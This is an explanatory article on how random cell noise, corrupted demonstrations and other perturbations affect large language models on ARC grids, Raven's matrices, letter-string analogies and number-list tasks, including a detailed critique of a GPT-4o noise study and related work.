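# How Noise and Small Input Changes Affect Large Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks

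## What are abstract reasoning tasks, and how can their inputs be perturbed?

Abstract reasoning is the ability to work out an unstated rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Psychologists have long measured it in people with puzzles made of shapes, letters and numbers. Computer scientists now give the same kinds of puzzles to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models write an answer by making these predictions one after another.

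A model that answers a puzzle correctly may have found the rule, or it may have relied on the puzzle's appearance, such as a layout that was common in its training text. To tell these apart, researchers change the input on purpose and check whether the answer changes as it should. They call such a change a perturbation, and the fraction of cells, characters or examples it alters is the noise level. Altering one cell gives a noise level of 11% in a 3×3 grid and about 0.1% in a 30×30 grid.

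### Four families of puzzle

The best-known family is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task has a few demonstrations, meaning worked pairs of an input grid and an output grid, and a test input for which the solver must produce the output. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, give the usual dimensions: three to five demonstrations, ten colours, and grids of up to 30×30 cells. The original corpus holds 1,000 tasks, and solving them takes only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. Here is a miniature task in the same style, with a digit for each colour and 0 for the black background:

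```
                   input      output
Demonstration 1    5 0 0      0 0 5
                   5 0 0      0 0 5
                   0 3 0      0 3 0

Demonstration 2    0 7 2      2 7 0
                   0 0 2      2 0 0
                   0 0 0      0 0 0

Test input         4 0 0      0 0 4   (correct answer)
                   4 4 0      0 4 4
                   0 0 0      0 0 0
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right.

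Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 test for people, use a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing. Suppose the first row shows one, two and three circles, the second shows one, two and three squares, and the third shows one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The two complete rows serve as demonstrations, and the missing picture is three triangles.

Letter-string analogies are shorter still. If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people answer *ijl*, because they read the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In number-list functions, the solver sees lists before and after an operation. For example, [4, 7, 2] becomes [7, 2], and [9, 1, 5, 5] becomes [1, 5, 5]. The rule is to drop the first number, so [6, 3] becomes [3].

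More than one rule fits the demonstrations in each of these families. "Replace the last letter with *d*" also fits *abc* → *abd*, and it turns *ijk* into *ijd*. Researchers call an answer correct when it follows the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind, and this matters a good deal once they add noise.

### From a coloured grid to a string of tokens

In text-only experiments, the experimenter converts each grid to text by replacing each colour with a digit and writing the rows one after another with a separator between them. The first input grid above might become "5 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 3 0". A program called a tokeniser then splits this string into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or one or more digits. The tokenisers of the GPT-4 family can merge up to three adjacent digits, so without spaces the row "500" becomes a single token. Changing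 its middle cell to 2 then replaces that token with a different one, "520", even though the other two cells are unchanged.

Writing the grid as a line also hides its vertical structure. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network reading a grid of width W as a flat sequence has to learn that the cell directly below position i is at position i + W. That distance is three positions in the miniature task and thirty in a 30-column grid, plus any separators. A task with four full-size demonstrations and a full-size test input contains nine grids, or 8,100 digits.

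So the size of a change in the picture is a poor guide to its size in the string. Rotating every grid by a quarter turn looks trivial to a person but moves nearly every digit. Recolouring one cell in the middle of a shape may be more noticeable, but it changes only one character.

### Five kinds of perturbation

After a **rule-preserving change** to a puzzle, the same abstract rule still fits every demonstration exactly. Examples are reordering the demonstrations, swapping one colour for another throughout, or flipping all the grids. Huang and colleagues train their models using quarter turns and flips, which give up to eight equivalent views of each example.

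A **corrupted demonstration** is one that the true rule no longer fits exactly. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a benchmark built on ARC tasks, show how to make one with care. One of their methods picks a coloured cell in the input or output grid and gives it a new colour, together with any touching cells of the same colour. They then run a program that implements the true rule, to confirm that the altered pair really breaks it. (They use these pairs as items for the model to judge or repair, and leave the demonstrations themselves clean.)

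A **confounding attribute** is an extra property with random values that don't affect the answer. In a Raven's matrix whose answer depends on the number and shape of objects, the experimenter might give each picture a random shade of grey. The solver has to work out which properties to ignore.

Experimenters can also give **values as probabilities**. The solver might read that a shape is a triangle with probability 0.8 and a square with probability 0.2, roughly as if someone had identified it from an unclear photo.

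The last kind is a **change of wording or spelling** in the text around the puzzle. The instructions are paraphrased, or contain typing errors or an irrelevant sentence, while the puzzle stays the same.

Applied to the mirror task, the five kinds give these results:

| Change | Kind | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two demonstrations | Rule-preserving | Same |
| Write 8 wherever 4 occurs | Rule-preserving | Same shape, now in 8s |
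| Change the bottom-left cell of the test input from 0 to 9 | Rule-preserving | Different: a 9 appears at bottom right |
| Turn every grid a quarter turn | Rule-preserving, if the rule is "mirror across an axis" | The old answer, turned |
| Change the bottom-left cell of the first output from 0 to 6 | Corrupted demonstration | Same, if the solver allows for errors |
| Put a random number in front of each grid | Confounding attribute | Same |
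| Give each test cell its written colour with probability 0.9 | Values as probabilities | Same, as the most probable grid |
| Write "Fnd teh rule" in the instructions | Wording or spelling | Same |

It is easy to score the test input with the 9 incorrectly. The demonstrations are unchanged, so the rule is too, and a solver that follows it will copy the 9 to the other side. If the experimenter compares that output with the original answer, a correct response will be marked wrong.

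The corrupted demonstration is harder, because "same" depends on what the solver may assume. Another possible rule is to mirror the grid and, if the left column of the input has any colour in it, put a 6 in the bottom-left corner. This rule fits both demonstrations exactly, including the corrupted one, and gives an answer with a 6 in the corner for the test input. Most people would probably prefer the plain mirror rule, accepting one error in the data in exchange for a simpler rule, but nothing in the puzzle indicates that errors are possible, and ordinary ARC tasks contain none. Beger and colleagues similarly caution that some of their own corrupted pairs may fit another rule that also explains the demonstrations.

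If the nine test cells are independent and each has its written colour with probability 0.9, the whole grid is correct as written with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Any grid that differs in one cell has a probability of at most 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 0.04. The original answer is therefore still the best single guess, though it is probably wrong.

### How researchers score the answers

ARC scores answers by exact match, so an answer counts only if every cell is right. The usual protocol allows two attempts per task. Some researchers also report partial cell match, the share of cells that agree with the correct grid. If the answer and the correct grid differ in size, one can pad both to a common size and count the padding as a mismatch, as Beger and colleagues do for a related distance measure.

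Partial match and exact match can both mislead. On the mirror task, a model that returns an entirely black grid gets six of nine cells right, a partial match of 67%, without applying the rule. A model that copies the test input unchanged gets 56%. Exact match correctly gives both zero, but it also gives zero to a model that mirrors the grid properly except for one wrong cell. Exact match also becomes much stricter as grids get larger. If a model got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, it would solve 91% of 3×3 grids, 37% of 10×10 grids and about 0.01% of 30×30 grids. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a small rise in cell errors under noise can cause a steep fall in exact match even if the model is still applying the right rule.

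Exact match also tests only one use of a rule. Beger and colleagues tested five others on ARC tasks: writing the rule as a program, judging whether new pairs follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a corrupted pair, and working back from an output to a possible input. Their three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84–89% of the standard tasks. The five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21–58% of tasks. Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test (five independent tests at 90% each would give 59%), and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. But that requirement doesn't explain why the models often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly.

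A language model's answers can vary even when its input stays the same. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random, with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. It gives each token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If two candidate digits have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

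The set of tasks a model passes can change considerably between runs, even when its total score barely changes. In two runs of the *PotARCin* tests, GPT-5.4 passed 185 and 188 of 400 tasks, but only 146 tasks were passed in both runs. The outcome changed on 81 tasks, about a fifth of the total. Some of these changes may come from newly sampled test items rather than the model's own randomness. Either way, a noise study needs repeated runs on clean input before it can attribute a changed answer to the noise. It also needs them to interpret a consistency score, which is the share of problems with the same outcome with and without noise.

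### Language models, reasoning models and their ARC scores

The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, separates base language models, which answer in a single pass, from reasoning systems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, where it can propose a rule, try it on the demonstrations and drop it if it fails. A base model that goes straight to the output grid can't test a rule this way before it starts writing its answer.

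Many of the noise studies used models from around 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-4o, a base model, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark; GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained this version on the benchmark's public training tasks.

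Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grid format but uses rules with several steps that depend on one another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games without instructions, in which the system must discover both the mechanics and the goal. The strongest entries for November 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results* are close to the ceiling on all three:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
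|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and 62.7% with the standard one, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and 70.3%, respectively.

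In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reported that every type of system lost half to two thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which both use static grids. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits. GPT-6.2 now loses less than three points, but smaller models still lose much more. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, drops from 84.5% to 49.3%.

GPT-4o's 5% accuracy also limits what a noise experiment on such a model can find. It would solve about 20 of 400 tasks of that difficulty, and noise could turn a right answer into a wrong one only on those 20.

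## What happens when random cells in ARC grids are changed?

In *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, Khandalkar, Shinde and colleagues (2025) changed random cells in the demonstrations of seven ARC tasks and counted how often GPT-4o still produced the correct output. GPT-4o could solve only about one ARC task in twenty, so they picked tasks it already solved, where noise could lower its score. At the lowest noise level they discuss, its score often fell from 30 correct answers out of 30 to almost none.

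They concluded that GPT-4o relies heavily on memorised patterns and much less on general rules. The drop is large, but the noise was far heavier than the paper's wording suggests, and the design doesn't rule out other explanations.

### How the algorithm adds noise

A task qualified if GPT-4o solved it in more than half of 30 noise-free trials. Three of the seven tasks have two demonstrations, and the other four have three. The paper's main illustration is task 272f95fa. Its input grids are black except for two horizontal and two vertical lines of colour 8, which divide the grid into nine regions. In the output, the five regions that form a plus sign each get a colour: 2 at the top, 4 on the left, 6 in the centre, 3 on the right and 1 at the bottom. The corner regions stay black.

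Here is a reduced version of one demonstration, with noise in three cells of each grid:

```
Clean input     Clean output
0080080         0082280
8888888         8888888
0080080         4486683
8888888         8888888
0080080         0081180

Noisy input     Noisy output
0080080         0082280
8888088         8883888
0080480         4486683
8888888         8888888
2080080         0181080
```

The algorithm has four steps:

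1. Count the cells in the grid: T = rows × columns.
2. Choose a noise level n between 0 and 1 and compute floor(n × T), which is n × T rounded down to a whole number.
3. Pick that many different positions at random.
4. Replace the value at each position with a different one, drawn from the values that already occur in the input or output grid.

The reduced grid has 35 cells, so a noise level of 0.1 means 3 changes (3.5 rounded down). A prompt contains either noisy inputs with clean outputs or clean inputs with noisy outputs. The test input stays clean in both cases.

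Khandalkar and colleagues limited the replacements to existing values so that no unrealistic colours would enter the grids. In task 272f95fa, this works for the outputs but not for the inputs. Clean inputs contain only 0 and 8, while the combined pool of replacement values also has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. When the algorithm replaces a 0 in an input, five of the six possible new values are colours that no clean input contains, so a careful solver could spot most of the noise by colour alone.

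Noisy inputs also still allow a sensible rule that fits the demonstrations, which is to remove the stray cells and then fill the regions. ARC-style tasks sometimes require this kind of tidying. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks around 16 concepts, including "Clean Up". A solver that uses this longer rule will also get the clean test input right. Many of the stray cells don't matter, because filling the regions covers them. In the first demonstration of 272f95fa, the five coloured regions cover 140 of the 342 cells.

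No simple rule predicts where random cells will appear in noisy outputs, so even a solver with the right rule in mind would have to accept that the examples contain errors.

The same noise level can damage some tasks much more than others. In aabf363d, another of the seven, a single coloured cell in one corner gives the colour for the large shape in the middle. The grid is 7×7, so a noise level of 0.05 changes two cells. The noise has only a 2 in 49 chance (about 4%) of changing the corner cell in any one demonstration, but the stray cells look just like it, and two demonstrations give the solver little evidence about which lone cell matters. In 272f95fa, the regions contain between 12 and 60 cells in the first demonstration, so a few wrong cells barely obscure a region's colour.

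### The copies, prompts and temperatures

Khandalkar and colleagues made one, three or nine noisy versions of each original demonstration, because more examples might help the model solve the task despite the noise. A task with two demonstrations therefore has 2, 6 or 18 examples in its prompt. With nine versions, each demonstration becomes either nine noisy inputs with the same clean output or one clean input with nine noisy outputs.

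They also wrote two prompts. The original asks for the common rule behind the examples, gives the examples and the test input, and doesn't mention noise. The new one says that the input grids (or the output grids) contain random noise. When there are three or nine copies of each example, it also says which ones belong together, such as Examples 1 to 9 and Examples 10 to 18.

GPT-4o answered at temperatures 0 and 1. Each task and noise level has 24 conditions, which combine two places for the noise, three numbers of copies, two prompts and the two temperatures. The plots show the number of correct answers out of 30 trials and the average share of matching cells.

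### How much noise is 0.05?

The paper mistakenly writes its noise levels with percent signs. It calls 0.05% a minimal level, uses 0.125% in its illustrations and mentions a range from 0% to 0.3%. In the formula, however, n is a fraction, and in the paper's worked example n = 0.2 changes 20% of the cells. The axis of the results plot for 272f95fa runs from 0.000 to 0.225.

Read literally, 0.05% would change nothing, because the formula would alter a cell only in a grid of at least 2,000 cells, and the largest ARC grid has 900. The prompts in the appendix also suggest that the value is a fraction of 0.05, or 5%. One of the noisy output grids there has 18 rows and 19 columns, or 342 cells, and roughly 14 to 17 of them differ from the clean version. A fraction of 0.05 would change floor(17.1), or 17 cells.

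The numbers of changed cells are then as follows:

| Noise level | 7×7 grid | 18×19 grid | 20×20 grid | 20×20 grid, if the level were a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 6 | 42 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.225 | 11 | 76 | 90 | 0 |

The "minimal" noise changes one cell in 20, which is like having a wrong character every three or four words in ordinary text. Unless a grid has fewer than 20 cells, in which case the formula rounds down to zero, every demonstration contains noise, so there is no clean pair on which the model could check a rule.

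Two wrong cells in a 7×7 grid might count as the kind of minor perturbation that the paper claims defeats the model, but seventeen wrong cells in each copy of a larger grid is a lot of noise. We can infer little from the results about how a single wrong cell in the larger grid would affect the model.

### What happened to GPT-4o's scores

Without noise, GPT-4o at temperature 0 solved all seven tasks, often with 30 correct answers out of 30. At a noise level of 0.05, accuracy fell sharply and was often close to zero. Noise in the inputs and noise in the outputs both reduced accuracy. Khandalkar and colleagues report that the model often failed to recognise the transformation when the inputs were noisy and tended to infer wrong rules when the outputs were noisy.

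Increasing the number of copies from one to three to nine did not reliably raise accuracy, and in several cases accuracy fell. Telling the models about the noise helped slightly, mainly at temperature 0.

Khandalkar and colleagues describe the curves for only one task, 272f95fa, and apply the same description to the other six. On 272f95fa, the new prompt did better than the original at low noise levels, particularly with more copies. At higher levels, GPT-4o did about equally badly with both prompts. The researchers also say that more examples contributed to accuracy on this task, which seems to conflict with their general finding. The two statements could both be true if copies help on some tasks and hurt on others, but the paper doesn't discuss which tasks or why. A comparison between tasks would have been useful, because much more depends on each cell in aabf363d than in 272f95fa.

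A score near zero also doesn't show why the model failed. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the correct grid exactly, and when noise is added to the outputs, every example output in the prompt contains stray cells. A model might fill all five regions correctly and then add a few stray cells because the examples have them. At a noise level of 0.05, such an answer would match about 95% of the correct grid and still score zero. Neither prompt says that the answer should be free of noise.

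The share of matching cells could help distinguish this case from one where the model no longer applies the rule at all, but only if the share is high. In task 272f95fa, for example, a model that copied the first input grid unchanged would already match 59% of the cells in the correct output.

Even without noise, GPT-4o made significantly more mistakes at temperature 1, and its answers varied more. Khandalkar and colleagues take this as evidence that ARC tasks depend on consistent, rule-based reasoning. But scoring long grids by exact match could explain much of the effect. A model that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 at every cell always picks that digit at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it gets a 300-cell answer entirely correct only about 5% of the time, whether or not it has found the rule.

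Khandalkar and colleagues' results gave no sign that some randomness helps the model cope with noisy inputs, though they had suggested it might. The effect of the noise is easier to see at temperature 0 because temperature 1 adds errors of its own.

### How much information do nine copies hold?

It is surprising that nine copies didn't help more, because together they contain almost everything that the noise removed. Take a noise level of 0.1 and suppose that each cell in each copy changes independently with that probability. (The algorithm fixes the number of changes per grid, which makes almost no difference here.) The clean value of a given cell is still in the majority unless the noise has hit it in at least five of the nine copies. The probability of that is

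```
P(5 or more of 9) = Σ (k = 5 to 9)  C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k)
                  ≈ 0.00083 + 0.00006 + 0.000003 + ...
                  ≈ 0.0009
```

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of nine. A solver could therefore lay the nine grids on top of one another, take the majority value at each position and get nearly the clean grid back. The table gives the average number of cells, out of 342, for which the noise has hit most of the copies:

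| Noise level | 1 copy | 3 copies | 9 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 36 | 6.7 |

Voting works better still if it picks the most frequent value, even without a majority, because wrong values rarely match. In task 272f95fa, an altered cell can take any of six wrong values. At a noise level of 0.1, the chance that some wrong value appears at least as often as the right one is about 0.00004 per cell, so the vote would restore the whole 342-cell grid about 98.6% of the time. At 0.2, it would leave fewer than one wrong cell on average.

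A solver that voted across the nine copies would therefore face almost the original task, which GPT-4o could do. GPT-4o evidently either didn't vote or voted poorly.

One possible reason is the length of the prompt. Nine copies of the first demonstration of 272f95fa take up 18 grids and 6,156 digits before the second demonstration begins. To compare one cell across the copies, the model has to find the same position in nine noisy grids, each starting 684 digits after the last. The prompts call for the output directly and include no suggestion to write out a cleaned-up demonstration first, which is probably where someone with pen and paper would start.

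The experiment therefore tests two abilities at once, inferring a rule from imperfect examples and lining up long strings of digits. Khandalkar and colleagues report no test that separates the two. They could have asked GPT-4o only to restore the clean demonstrations, or computed the vote themselves and put the result in the prompt. If GPT-4o solved the task from the voted grids, as it should when the vote restores them completely, then its difficulty with nine copies would come from combining them.

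Another possible reason is that the model did not account for errors. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa, 2021) gives a theory of solvers that search for a hidden program using partly corrupted examples. The chance of finding the right program depends on how well the solver's loss function, which sets the penalty for each mismatch, suits the process that produced the noise. Under certain conditions, that chance rises with the number of noisy examples.

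This suggests why copies might help one solver and hinder another. A solver that tolerates a few wrong cells gets more evidence for the true rule from each extra copy, while one that requires every example to fit exactly gets more exceptions to explain. Khandalkar and colleagues similarly suggest that, where accuracy fell, the model may have built the noise into its rule because the original prompt doesn't mention noise. On 272f95fa, telling the model about the noise helped most when there were more copies, which fits this explanation, though it is only one task.

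The announcement could also have been clearer. In the single-copy condition, it describes several noisy input grids mapping to the same output, when each output has only one. It doesn't give the noise level or mention that the test input is clean. The study measured the modest benefit with just one awkwardly worded prompt, and a better one might help more.

### How far do the results reach?

The study uses seven of 400 tasks and includes only tasks that GPT-4o solved. The abstract's claim that GPT-4o solves "all ARC tasks at zero noise" refers to these seven. Two of them, bda2d7a6 and bda2d7a6-a, share an identifier. According to *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, most ARC puzzles have one test input but a few have two. The two tasks may therefore be different test inputs for the same puzzle, in which case the study covers six rules.

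The selection also affects the baseline. A task could qualify with 16 correct answers out of 30, and scores on tasks that barely qualified will tend to be somewhat lower in a second round, even without noise. This can't explain a fall from 30 correct answers to nearly zero, but it could explain part of a smaller fall.

The 30 trials may also provide less evidence than they seem to. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, and the paper doesn't report whether each trial used a new noise pattern. If all 30 used the same pattern, a score of 0 out of 30 is close to a single observation, and altering different cells might have given a different result. Scores fell steeply on several tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain everything, but it could explain some of the ups and downs between one, three and nine copies.

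Each task also had only one test input, so a score of 30 out of 30 on clean grids means that GPT-4o answered one question correctly 30 times. This is weak evidence that it had the general rule before noise was added. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test inputs for each of their 1,600 new tasks. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual answers right, but every model they tested solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If GPT-4o's rules also worked for only some clean grids, noise may have disrupted a partial understanding that looked complete because the single test input was easy.

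Khandalkar and colleagues also tested LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek R1, but neither model solved any of the seven tasks even without noise, so noise could not lower their scores. Only the GPT-4o results can therefore support the abstract's statement that noise significantly degrades performance "across all models". The comparison between models is also weak, because the paper lists the other two models' failure among its reasons for choosing these tasks.

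DeepSeek R1's score of zero is odd, since it is a reasoning model and a base model could do these tasks. The scoring method may have contributed to the result. The study's program extracted grids of numbers from each response by matching text patterns, and a reasoning model can write several trial grids before its final one. Mondorf and colleagues handled this by taking the last valid grid in a response. Khandalkar and colleagues don't say how their program chose when a response contained several grids.

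The noise experiment is a poor test of the claim about memorisation. GPT-4o may have seen the seven tasks before, since they are public and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* warns that many leading models had trained on GitHub data containing solutions to public ARC tasks. If so, its scores without noise would overstate its reasoning ability. But the test input was the same in every condition, so a model that had memorised the answer could have given it despite the noise. The collapse in scores suggests, if anything, that GPT-4o was using the demonstrations. It may have used them to find a rule or to match a pattern, and either process can go wrong when every demonstration contains errors.

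Khandalkar and colleagues contrast the model with people, whom they describe as naturally resilient to small distortions, but they tested no people. Most people would probably recognise the pattern in a coloured picture of 272f95fa despite 17 stray cells. It's much less clear that they would recognise it in the 342 digits that GPT-4o received, or that they could still solve aabf363d after several random cells appeared alongside the one that matters.

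### What is known about newer models

No replication of this experiment, with GPT-4o or a newer model, appears to have been published as of December 2026. A replication would now be easier because the best current models solve more than 98% of ARC-AGI-1, so an experimenter could add noise to nearly the whole benchmark instead of choosing a handful of tasks to suit the model. Reasoning models can also write out a corrected grid before they answer, which may make them much better at using several copies.

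The closest evidence comes from a test by Beger and colleagues, in which models judged whether new pairs follow a task's rule. The demonstrations in this test are clean, so once a model has a rule, it only has to notice errors in the new pairs. The models generally had more trouble detecting errors made by people than errors from the other corruption methods. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate in 8 of the 12 combinations of corruption type and task set.

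About 71% of the pairs in this test were invalid, and a model that always answered "invalid" would score 19.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on P-ARC, the study's other set of tasks. Every model scored well above that baseline on ARC-AGI-1. On P-ARC, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.0% and MiniMax M2.5 only 14.0%, so there is little evidence that some recent models could tell a corrupted pair from a valid one on those tasks. Spotting an error with clean demonstrations to compare against should be easier than finding the rule when all the demonstrations are noisy. Random stray cells are probably easier to spot than a plausible human mistake.

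A replication would also benefit from asking models to write the rule as a short program in addition to the output grid. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained small models to do both, then ran the programs on the test input. The programs produced some correct solutions that direct grid generation did not. The study didn't test random cell noise, but in an experiment that did, a correct program alongside an incorrect grid would show that the model had found the rule but failed to carry it out. Such failures can't be identified from Khandalkar and colleagues' scores.

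## Can models find a rule when some of the examples are wrong?

In the ARC noise experiment, every demonstration contained errors. Other researchers have corrupted only some of the demonstrations. The true rule still fits most of them, so a solver can in principle find it by looking for the rule that fits the most examples. Some of these researchers also ask the model for the rule itself, as a sentence or a short program, and run it on new inputs, so a failure can't come from a slip in writing out a long answer.

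Models from 2023 to 2025 usually lost accuracy when some of the examples were wrong. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than half, and it seems to depend on how many correct examples remain and on whether the wrong ones fit a different rule.

### One wrong example in eight

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues ran an early test in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023). They tested GPT-4 on 250 number-list tasks with eight examples each, and replaced one or two numbers in the output of one, two or four of the examples. For instance, if the rule is to drop the first number, [4, 7, 2] → [7, 2] might become [4, 7, 2] → [7, 5].

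GPT-4 proposed five rules in plain English and translated each into a Python program. The researchers ran the programs on the eight examples, kept the one that fitted best, and showed GPT-4 the examples that program got wrong. They repeated this for up to three rounds. A task counted as solved if the final rule was right on all eight unseen inputs.

GPT-4 solved 61.2% of the tasks without noise. It did substantially worse with one wrong example, and worse again with two and four. A note in the prompt that some examples might be noisy recovered part of the loss. Qiu and colleagues also give exact figures for some other set-ups:

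| Tasks solved (%) | No wrong examples | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, five rules, up to three rounds | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, five rules, up to three rounds | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

With a single attempt, GPT-4's score fell by less than four points when one example was wrong, while the two models that revised their rules lost more than half of their score. They were weaker models, which may explain the difference, but the revision procedure probably increased the loss. The true rule fits seven of the eight examples, and the procedure stops early only when a rule fits all eight. Until then, it keeps showing the model the wrong example. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions to its rules instead of starting again. In one case, it changed "remove the value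 2" to a rule that removes 6 if the list contains a 6 and otherwise removes 2. Adding an exception like this can make a rule fit a wrong example but give wrong answers on new lists.

Qiu and colleagues also ran the comparison with people that the ARC study lacked. Crowdworkers wrote rules for 50 of the tasks, with and without one wrong example. Other crowdworkers then compared these rules with GPT-4's on two criteria, clarity and "supportiveness", meaning how well a rule agrees with the examples. The table shows how much noise changed the share of comparisons in which a rule was at least as good as its competitor:

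| Relative change under noise | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, with a hint about errors | −16.9% | +1.4% |
| Clarity, no hint | −18.1% | −7.6% |
| Supportiveness, with a hint | −31.3% | −33.6% |
| Supportiveness, no hint | −57.6% | −38.9% |

The paper concludes that GPT-4's ratings generally dropped more than people's. That holds for three of the four rows, but the clarity ratings are weak evidence because the raters barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on supportiveness, with a kappa of 0.54. Supportiveness ratings fell about equally for people and GPT-4 when they knew that there might be errors, and fell more for GPT-4 when they didn't. So people may have been better mainly at suspecting an error without a hint. This is uncertain, because the true rule doesn't fit the corrupted example, and a rater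 could have marked it down for that.

### Ten examples, with up to three wrong

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to arithmetic and ciphers. Each problem had ten examples, zero to three of which were wrong. The researchers warned the model that some examples might be wrong and asked it to write the rule as a Python function. They then ran the function on ten new inputs and counted the problem as solved only if all ten outputs were right.

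| Task | Rule | Correct example | Wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add in base 7, 8 or 9 | 34 + 62 = 126 (base 7) | 34 + 62 = 96 (base 10) |
| Caesar cipher | Shift every letter by the same number of places | cab → fde (shift of 3) | cab → fke |
| Atbash cipher | Swap a with z, b with y, and so on | cab → xzy | cab → xzn |
| Keyboard cipher | Replace a, b, c… with q, w, e… in keyboard order | cab → eqw | cab → epw |
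| List functions | 250 different rules | [6, 3] → [3] | [6, 3] → [8] |

The wrong examples in the arithmetic task follow a different rule, ordinary base-10 addition. In the other tasks, they contain random letters or numbers, so they don't suggest any particular alternative rule.

In the first experiment, the models had to write the function immediately, with no intermediate steps. None of them could solve the arithmetic problems this way. The other results, averaged over three runs, were uneven:

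| Problems solved (%) | No wrong examples | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, list functions | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, list functions | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |

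As expected, scores on list functions dropped slightly with one wrong example and declined steadily with more. The results on Caesar tasks were more surprising, because one wrong example raised GPT-4o's score by seven points but halved the score of DeepSeek-V3, another non-reasoning model of similar strength.

DeepSeek-V3's accuracy probably collapsed largely because the model wasn't allowed to write intermediate steps. Finding a Caesar shift requires counting places in the alphabet and comparing the counts across words. When Li and colleagues let the model reason step by step before answering, it solved 80.5% of the Caesar problems with one wrong example, only four percentage points less than when all the examples were correct.

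Li and colleagues take GPT-4o's improvement as a sign that moderate noise sometimes helps. Their three runs varied by only about half a point, but rerunning the same problems doesn't show how much the result depends on which examples those problems contain. The gain amounts to seven of the 100 Caesar problems. Suppose GPT-4o solved 14 problems it had previously missed and missed 7 it had previously solved. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in five. Swapping one correct example for another might also have changed the results on a few problems, and Li and colleagues report no such control. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's gain on the same task was one point.

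### Errors that follow a rule of their own

In the step-by-step experiment, one base-10 example lowered DeepSeek-V3's scores on the three arithmetic tasks by 6, 13 and 14 points, an average of 11. One random error lowered its scores on the ciphers and list functions by an average of 6 points. The tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there is good reason to expect base-10 examples to do more harm, because three base-10 sums all support the same alternative rule, while three random errors are wrong in unrelated ways.

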